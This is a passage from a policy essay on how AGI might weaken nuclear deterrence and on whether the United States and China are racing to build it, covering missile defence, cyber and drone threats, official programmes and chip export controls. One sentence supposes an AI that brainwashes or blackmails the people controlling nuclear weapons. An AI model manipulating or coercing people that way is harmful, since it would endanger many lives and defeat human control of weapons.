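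That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale (2026) forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. That might be enough for a much richer state, but not if it had to fire several interceptors at each missile.

Even the tenfold fall in costs is uncertain. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. The other 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching their products. If AI eliminated all research, development, administration and sales costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting the remaining costs by 70 to 80 per cent.

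Pimpale replies that many components are expensive only because firms spend so much on designing and testing them. A star tracker, a sensor that measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. This makes large savings plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but is weaker evidence about the cost of putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit.

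The defender could also make its missiles harder to intercept. Fearon points to cheap decoys and to hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. If that failed, the defender could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon also suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. Deterrence could therefore survive a perfect missile shield, but in a more dangerous form.

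### Attacking command systems

A cyberattack needs little new hardware, so it could become possible sooner than the other methods. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are old-fashioned and not connected to any network, but they think hackers might target the systems that transmit orders. An earthquake-proof bunker would not help if the leaders inside could not reach their forces. The attacker would have to get into the networks that carry launch orders, stay there undetected and disable them at the right moment.

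Fearon proposes isolating these systems more rigorously from outside networks. Forces that have to rely on radio could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. To disarm its rival permanently, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

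Advances in AI also help defenders find and repair their own weaknesses. Because either side might have secretly penetrated the other's systems, neither could be sure its own forces would work as planned. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could make both sides slightly more reluctant to attack, although he takes seriously the possibility that one side would gain a large lead in finding and using such weaknesses.

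Measured AI abilities support only part of the case for this route. Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can find software vulnerabilities, but an attack on nuclear command would also require access to secret, isolated equipment, and the attacker could not rehearse on the real target. Even Pimpale, who cites Mythos, doubts that AI could hack a missile-warning system outright. He expects it to confuse or delay the people who rely on the system, or make them less confident in what they see.

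Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He doubts that such mind control is possible, and adds that if it were, nuclear deterrence might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

### Mass-producing drones

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that could slip into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. The drones would need enough range and power to reach guarded sites, enough stealth to avoid discovery and some way to damage a weapon. They would be little use against a submarine at sea. Ukraine showed that a similar attack on a smaller scale can work against exposed aircraft when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there.

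A sudden attack on leaders might be easier than an attack on the weapons. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if the United States feared assassination by drone, it could let more people give the order. Killing the president would then be less likely to prevent retaliation, but the risk of an unauthorised launch would rise.

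Aschenbrenner expects AI-run factories to build more robots and factories until the leader in the race can produce billions of drones. He expects superintelligence to make existing armies obsolete within years. Fearon expects this to take longer, because production and military training involve thousands of decisions by people who may disagree. Robots could do much of the physical work, but building such a force depends on advances in robotics and manufacturing as well as on intelligence.

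### Whether defenders could keep up

Few of these countermeasures need AGI, but they all take time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, they could be temporarily vulnerable. They would have warning if a rival built satellites and interceptors, but might have none if it suddenly got better at analysing the intelligence it already had.

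Pimpale estimates that a state could build the forces for a disarming strike two to five years after it gained a sufficient lead in AI. Defenders could expand their arsenals or raise their alert levels in the meantime, but he expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one. He also accepts that AI would stop speeding up research once people could not run experiments fast enough.

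His timetable relies heavily on extrapolation. He cites tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In those tests, the systems of 2026 handled hour-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. He expects AI to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, based on the trend in such results. He assumes that progress in software will carry over to aerospace engineering, but calls the automation of hardware design "more speculative" because current systems often make mistakes about the physical world.

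Fearon argues that greater intelligence would not remove the attacker's main problem, which is that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. AI could run more detailed simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the enemy that might be wrong. A defender can also add uncertainty easily. For example, a general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let an outsider predict the choice.

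There are also political obstacles. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used this advantage to attack it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would then risk American cities on its answer. Pimpale replies that more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make an attack easier to contemplate. The country leading in AGI might not even have to attack, because its rival might give in if it believed that resistance was hopeless.

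The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. This fits the evidence better than Aschenbrenner's confidence in complete dominance. It is also consistent with Fearon's conclusion, which is about states whose nuclear forces are well prepared to withstand a surprise attack. China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it is further from meeting that condition than Russia or the United States.

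### The danger of a false belief

A state that believes its deterrent is about to fail has the same reasons to act whether or not it is right. As Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an adversary's AI that could reliably find submarines might erode confidence in a state's ability to retaliate. A rumour of such a system might have a similar effect.

Such beliefs would be hard to check. In 1949 American aircraft caught debris from the first Soviet nuclear test in paper filters, which gave the United States physical evidence that its nuclear monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave similar evidence. A government might not immediately recognise a superintelligence even if it saw one.

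A frightened government could put its missiles on higher alert or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors detected an attack. It would then have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib also mention "dead hand" systems, which would fire automatically unless someone regularly told them not to. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union's dead hand system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, which might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Each of these measures strengthens deterrence against a deliberate attack but makes an accidental war more likely.

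Fear could also lead a state to attack first. In another chapter of the RAND volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel compelled to strike if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent, even on incomplete information. The strategist Karl Mueller, also in that volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how quickly it arrives. He compares a state facing defeat in the race to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Such a state might sabotage its rival's AI project without using nuclear weapons.

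Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, because leaders would rarely gain enough to justify the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He advises making nuclear forces more secure instead of racing for AGI. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

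The volume's contributors also disagree about whether faster progress would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. Faster development could shorten this period, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

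Brundage thinks the speed of change is a danger. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and diplomatic channels that made the Cold War somewhat stable, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Kreps's proposal also requires states to reveal enough for others to follow their progress. She acknowledges that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is open about its AI could fall behind one that stays secretive.

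## Is the United States running a military race to AGI?

People who say that the United States is racing to AGI may mean that private companies are building frontier systems (the most capable AI models of their day), that the armed forces are adopting those systems, or that the state is running its own programme to build AGI. The first two are happening. None of the major AI initiatives that the Trump administration had announced by December 2026 is a state programme to build AGI. A secret programme is possible, though the chips, electricity and researchers it needed would be hard to hide.

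The government's new vocabulary makes this harder to follow. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. In the meantime, Marine Corps guidance treats the new term as covering the same technologies as the old, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports. A program that sorts invoices can therefore count as "super intelligence", even though it is far from superintelligence in the usual sense.

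*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the official term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the name change as part of Trump's attempt to improve AI's poor public image. The term "super intelligence" in an office's name is therefore very weak evidence that anyone there is trying to build a superintelligence.

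### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for a state AGI programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 it published 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is closer to superintelligence than to what most forecasters mean by AGI.

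The Commission wanted the Pentagon to help prioritize the project. It also stressed partnerships with private companies and published no investment plan, so companies might have done much of the work under government contracts. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the project by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

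The proposal attracted attention because of who made it. Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter that criticised the recommendation, described the Commission as well respected in Washington. A journalist in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for it "threadbare". The programme was meant to win a race with China, so the Commission needed good evidence that China was already racing. If China was not, the programme might start a race.

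The Commission can advise Congress but cannot create a programme or spend money on one. When Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February, they still wanted lawmakers to establish the project. Axios found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in regulating AI companies. The Trump administration shares both attitudes. It has since adopted the Commission's language about a race and a Manhattan Project, but for a programme with a different purpose.

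### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme, by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces in full, he said America was in a race for dominance in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The stated goal, however, is to use AI to speed up scientific research.

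The Energy Department is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers with the government's scientific datasets. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes this as a "closed-loop" system. For example, an AI might propose a new material, a robotic laboratory might make and test it, and the AI would use the results to choose the next experiment.

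Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, semiconductors and nuclear energy. It had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one. None of these tasks requires AGI. A model that predicts the properties of alloys could be very useful without being able to write a contract or plan a military campaign.

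The Genesis Mission could still bring AGI closer. The platform is supposed to support large-scale model training, and better semiconductors would help every AI developer. The order also lists faster AI development and stronger national security among the mission's expected benefits. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so if its scientists built AGI, the first mover would command a nuclear arsenal.

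The order contains no budget, and its main steps depend on "available appropriations", meaning money that Congress has provided. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore no guide to how much the government will spend. The programme is also less new than it sounds. Tech Policy Press points out that parts of it resemble an Energy Department initiative on AI for science and security that the Biden administration launched in 2024.

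### The armed forces as customers

The Pentagon uses much more AI than it did a few years ago, but it is a customer of OpenAI and other developers. The companies decide which models to train, and they sell similar models to banks, hospitals and the general public.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which dates from 2021, the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described its mission as using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". The Vanguard USA reported that the office's programmes and partnerships continue as before, although the mission sounds like a bid for a decisive strategic advantage. The programmes include the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data to help commanders find targets. The Navy has separately asked for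 "Super Intelligence" concepts to help lay out the equipment inside a new attack submarine.

Adopting AI quickly can be part of an arms race even if nobody involved is trying to build AGI. An army that finds targets faster than its rival has an advantage, and the rival may respond by automating more of its own decisions. Military sales also give AI companies money and a reason to develop models with military uses in mind. Several companies have disagreed with the Pentagon about which uses to permit, but both sides assume the companies will keep building the models.

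The government has moved closer to frontier model development in cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026, Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

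The order presents early access as a way to protect American networks. It creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. An intelligence agency might also use early access to learn how to attack foreign networks, though the order provides for limits on how the government may use what it receives.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A company could release a model without showing it to the NSA or getting the agency's permission, whereas in a state AGI programme the government would own the model.

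### What the White House Accord requires

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In the passages that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, the companies promise four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
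- An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The companies also promised controls to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. None of the four layers restricts military use, limits how powerful a model may become or slows its development. A company could keep every promise and still build AGI as fast as possible and sell it to the armed forces.

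*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

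Administration officials met the companies on 3 December, two months after the signing, to discuss how to carry out the Accord. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

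If all six companies kept these promises, each would have less reason to fear that the others were gaining time by skipping safety work, which would ease the trust dilemma within the American industry. But the auditors report to a committee of the company they audit, so rivals may have no way to see their findings. The Accord also does nothing to reassure foreign governments, which would want to know what the American armed forces were doing with the models.

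### What the Super Intelligence Force does

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the government's AI policy. Its name suggests a new branch of the armed forces, and Trump had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, which is one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

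Trump gave the force the aims of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the force will not function as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the government should play. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how agencies could respond better with their existing legal powers.

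The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which it announced on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. One of its purposes is to protect American AI from foreign states, which fits the idea of AI as a strategic asset. But it also covers ordinary fraud, and *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, concludes that the task force's effect remains to be seen.

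Neither task force trains models or has announced a plan to build AGI, but such a plan could begin in the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the country's intelligence chief and a senior Pentagon official, and the president has asked them what the government's role should be. They could recommend a larger state programme, stricter oversight of companies or very little change.

### Military rivalry or commerce?

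Official statements support both explanations of American policy. In January 2025 Trump made it national policy to maintain America's dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). His order that December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also mentions national and economic security together. These lists are weak evidence of motive because they don't show which aim would take priority if the two conflicted.

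The people in charge also have mixed backgrounds. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", but he spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator. Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Trump also takes advice on AI from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use.

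Even arguments about China can be commercially motivated. Trump has resisted tighter regulation partly because he thinks a slowdown would help Chinese firms. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could refer to military or commercial competition. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg may well believe this, but Meta would benefit from such actions whether or not China posed a military threat.

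Light regulation does not prove that commerce matters more to the government than military advantage, because a government that wanted to win a military race might also leave companies alone if it thought they would work faster that way. Policies that sacrifice one aim for the other are more informative. Export controls on chips reduce American firms' sales, so they are good evidence of a security motive. On the other hand, the administration lets companies decide when to release their most capable models, even though foreign rivals could study or copy them. It would be strange to leave this decision to a company if officials believed that the next model might overturn the nuclear balance.

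The US government appears to be promoting a commercial race to AGI partly for military reasons. Rivalry with China affects how officials justify their policies and which foreign sales they forbid. Companies still decide what to build and when to release it, mainly to attract customers and investors. This falls short of the race the Commission recommended, but it could turn into one if officials came to believe that a decisive lead was within reach.

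Foreign governments might not see the difference between the administration's language and its programmes. A Chinese analyst who reads that the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office seeks decisive superiority in every domain cannot be sure that the office is mostly running the same programmes as before. Even if the programmes do not encourage a military race, the language could do so by making American restraint look less likely.

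### How a Manhattan-style project would differ

During the Second World War, the US Army directed the Manhattan Project, and companies built and ran many of its plants under contract. The government chose the goal, funded the work and owned the bombs. A similar AGI project could use the staff and data centres of today's AI companies, but the government would control the result.

| | Present arrangements | Manhattan-style AGI project |
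|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Each company | The federal government |
| Who pays | Investors and customers, including the armed forces | Mainly taxpayers |
| Who controls the trained model | The company | The government |
| Who decides on its release | The company, which may give officials early access | The government, which might keep it secret |
| What the armed forces can do with it | What the contract and the law allow | What the government decides |

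The last row matters most for deterrence. Today an American first mover would probably be a company based in a nuclear-armed state, with the armed forces among its customers. Under a Manhattan-style project, the government would command both the nuclear arsenal and the AGI. A rival state would have more reason to see the project as a threat to its survival, and would know which government was responsible.

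Supporters of such a project can point to some advantages. The government could protect trained models from foreign spies better than most companies can, and it could combine computing power now split among competitors. It might also end the race between American companies. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that fewer competing teams could mean more caution, but the remaining race with China would still reward speed and might become more hostile.

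### Why such a project is not inevitable

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would take over AGI development because superintelligence would be too important to national security to leave to start-ups. He expected the core AGI team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, while a trillion-dollar computing cluster was built at record speed. The earliest of those dates has arrived without any public sign of such a move, but the other two are still in the future.

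Military importance alone has rarely led to this outcome. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet the United States left most of their production in private hands and bought what it needed. It kept secrets at the final stages, when firms turned ordinary materials into weapons. A rival with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the designs and the engineers. Similarly, the armed forces could buy a model sold to the public and combine it with secret data, software and equipment.

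A nuclear bomb has no civilian use, so the government could control much of the supply chain without taking over the rest of the economy. AI models, however, have uses in almost every industry, so nationalising their development would disrupt a large commercial sector and might slow the progress the government wanted to accelerate.

The comparison with electricity fails if AGI needs little adaptation before it becomes militarily decisive. A system that could complete almost any task on request might design its own tools and organise its own work. A spy who copied it would then have most of what made it valuable, so the government would want to guard the trained model as closely as a weapon design. Officials can also control the supply of advanced chips, which are needed in vast numbers to train the most capable models, much as enriched uranium or plutonium is needed to make a bomb.

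Current uses of AI offer evidence both for and against a military race. A model that helps the Navy arrange equipment inside a submarine is one input to a long industrial process, so a rival that stole the model would still have to build the submarine. A model that can break into computer networks is closer to a finished weapon because it needs little extra hardware. The June 2026 order reflects this difference by singling out models for their cyber abilities and leaving the rest of the industry alone. Officials could extend that approach to other dangerous abilities, such as weapon design, without nationalising all AI development.

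Timing could also prevent a takeover. Politicians may not act until an AI system does something that alarms them. If several companies and countries have similar models and enough chips to run them by then, seizing one laboratory would give the government only a short lead. A takeover is more feasible if AI can do many ordinary jobs before it can carry out AI research. That might give the government several years to take control of the largest data centres before an intelligence explosion could begin.

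The government could also gain most of the powers of a Manhattan Project gradually, without announcing one. Officials might make early access compulsory, require security clearances for key researchers and then reserve the best models for the state. Each step could look like a modest response to theft or a cyberattack, and the companies could keep their names and shareholders throughout. The voluntary access scheme of June 2026 is far from that level of control.

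## Are China and the other nuclear-armed states racing to AGI?

A state can spend heavily on AI and use it in its armed forces without racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing only if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from a wish to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing state would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to hold back its competitors. Companies in both China and the United States are building highly capable models, and both countries' armed forces are adopting AI. The dispute is over whether the Chinese government's main aim is to reach AGI first.

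### What the Chinese government has planned

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for AI Plus, a campaign to spread AI through the economy. The guidelines set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with cheap, reliable models that fall far short of AGI.

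The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy from 2026 to 2030, includes AI Plus and gives examples of its goals, such as forecasting the output of wind and solar farms, breeding better crops, helping teachers and responding to disasters. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the Plan, up from six in the previous one.

AGI gets much less space. In a passage about agents, robots and other technologies, the government promises to encourage innovation while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the Plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the government left AGI out of its 2026 work report, which covers a single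 year, and infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal. She adds that the Chinese term can be translated as "general-purpose AI", which refers to how widely a system can be used rather than how closely it matches a human mind.

Costigan thinks the line about pathways is as close as the Plan comes to mentioning AGI, but the section on brain science has a more concrete goal, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The Plan lists this goal alongside projects on how the brain works and how to treat brain diseases, so it looks more like a research project than a national emergency.

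The Plan's most urgent language is about supply chains. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, and AGI is not on that list. A government would want better chips either to build AGI quickly or to protect itself from American sanctions.

The Plan also describes technology in military terms, such as storming "heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa compares this with the Trump administration's AI plan, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Chinese slogans are weak evidence of a military race if American ones are.

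Chinese officials also talk about the risks of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that drivers cannot accelerate with confidence if they do not control the brakes. In the Plan, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management throughout a system's life. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes official Chinese statements on AGI as more cautious than the American debate.

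A state racing to AGI would avoid rules that slow its developers, so these commitments are evidence that China is not racing. However, many Chinese technology rules exist to control what citizens can read and write, so a rule that delays a chatbot's release may not reflect any view about AGI.

### Who in China wants AGI

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said so publicly, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has named superintelligence as the final goal. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) contrasts these statements with the attitude of Chinese policymakers, who do not seem to focus on a race as their American counterparts do.

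Some state-funded scientists share the companies' ambition. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued "two bombs and one satellite", the programme that produced its first nuclear weapons and spacecraft. Like the American call for a Manhattan Project, this was an adviser's request for a crash programme, and neither government has publicly created one.

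Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the most detailed case that China's interest in AGI is serious. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”*, based on a 2023 study of scientific papers, concludes that China is moving towards broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy. It describes credible Chinese scholars working under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage". *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large language models, the text-trained systems behind most chatbots. *China’s Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide effort to reach AGI partly through robots, drones and vehicles that learn by acting in the physical world.

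This work shows that the usual comparison of giant language models and data centres could miss a Chinese AGI programme of another kind. But a robotics programme also has obvious uses in factories, and scientists everywhere describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. A mandate to be first shows that officials like the idea of leading, but not how much they would sacrifice for it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further. It traces AGI from the government's 2017 AI plan, which named generalisable intelligence as a research direction, to explicit goals that by 2025 officials had tied to modernisation targets. In this account, frontier research and AI Plus are inseparable parts of one strategy, so the spread of AI through the economy does not prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. This is a fair point, because factories and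 hospitals that buy AI also provide money and data for more capable models.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, takes a middle position. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be. This position fits the documents best. China has companies that want AGI, state-funded scientists pursuing it, and a government with many other uses for AI.

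### What the People's Liberation Army is buying

Doctrine gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) a strong reason to adopt AI. Chinese strategists describe modernisation as a progression from machines to networks and then to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other emerging technologies in war. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a Chinese military author who called the future of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". China wants to finish modernising the PLA by 2035 and to have "world-class" forces by 2049, according to Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US*, but neither deadline depends on AGI.

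*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and examines those for command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for tools to predict unrest from news and social media, to make and detect deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances above 200 miles. It also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it considers its officers weak at this. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

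AGI can't be built in six months on a small budget. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes the same researchers in *Foreign Affairs* describing a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" but seeking incremental gains. That is an arms race in military AI, and it could become dangerous even without AGI. Many of the requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. If a navy got much better at this, the United States might worry about its own second-strike capability, even if the software could do nothing else.

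The PLA often turns to civilian suppliers under a policy called military-civil fusion. An earlier policy, begun after 1978, encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping expanded it. It is meant to bring the civilian and military sectors closer together and let the armed forces use civilian technology. It also opens military contracts to new competitors. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, though their aims seem unchanged.

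*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The PLA published 1,249 award notices from May to December 2024, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023.

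The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. Two years of these contracts would pay for less than 1 per cent of one year of the Manhattan-scale AGI effort that Levin and Maas costed in 2020. McFaul and colleagues warn that their data leave out classified contracts, so the public records can't rule out a secret AGI programme. They do show that the PLA, like the Pentagon, meets its ordinary demand for AI by buying tools from companies that have other customers.

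A Chinese company would find it harder to refuse military work than an American one, because it would have much less legal and political protection. If a private Chinese company were the first mover, its systems could probably reach all of China's armed forces.

### How the chip controls work and where they stand

The United States is trying to slow China down, which is part of racing. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send China AI chips above certain performance limits, or the machines for making them. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer cannot simply supply China instead.

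The first limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia made versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, and a year later the department rewrote the rules to cover those. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in the summer.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20 although not its newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues cite this as one of several times the US has loosened its export controls, which they take as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They have a point, since officials who believed that computing power would decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to sell it to China for a quarter of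 the revenue.

Large-scale smuggling also undermines the export controls on AI chips, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. One proposed remedy is to make chips report their location, which would help officials find missing ones.

Even so, the controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the effect in the Five-Year Plan, which has several measures to get more out of China's existing hardware. The government wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local officials from building unneeded data centres, and move companies onto shared cloud services. Schaefer cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 per cent in China, against roughly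 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to years in which state-owned companies and government agencies ran their own computers by default. The resulting small data centres use scarce chips less efficiently than the big cloud companies do.

The chip shortage has also changed how companies release their models. Charles Sun, another DigiChina contributor, explains DeepSeek's decision to give its models away as a sensible response to the shortage. A company that cannot serve millions of customers may do better by letting others run its models and competing on efficiency.

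It is uncertain how much the controls have slowed China, because nobody can observe a China without them. The chip shortage has pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, which would also make a future supply of good chips more valuable. The shortage also affects the armed forces. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA looking for American-designed chips and using Chinese language models that developers had trained on American hardware. They conclude that looser controls would help China's military AI.

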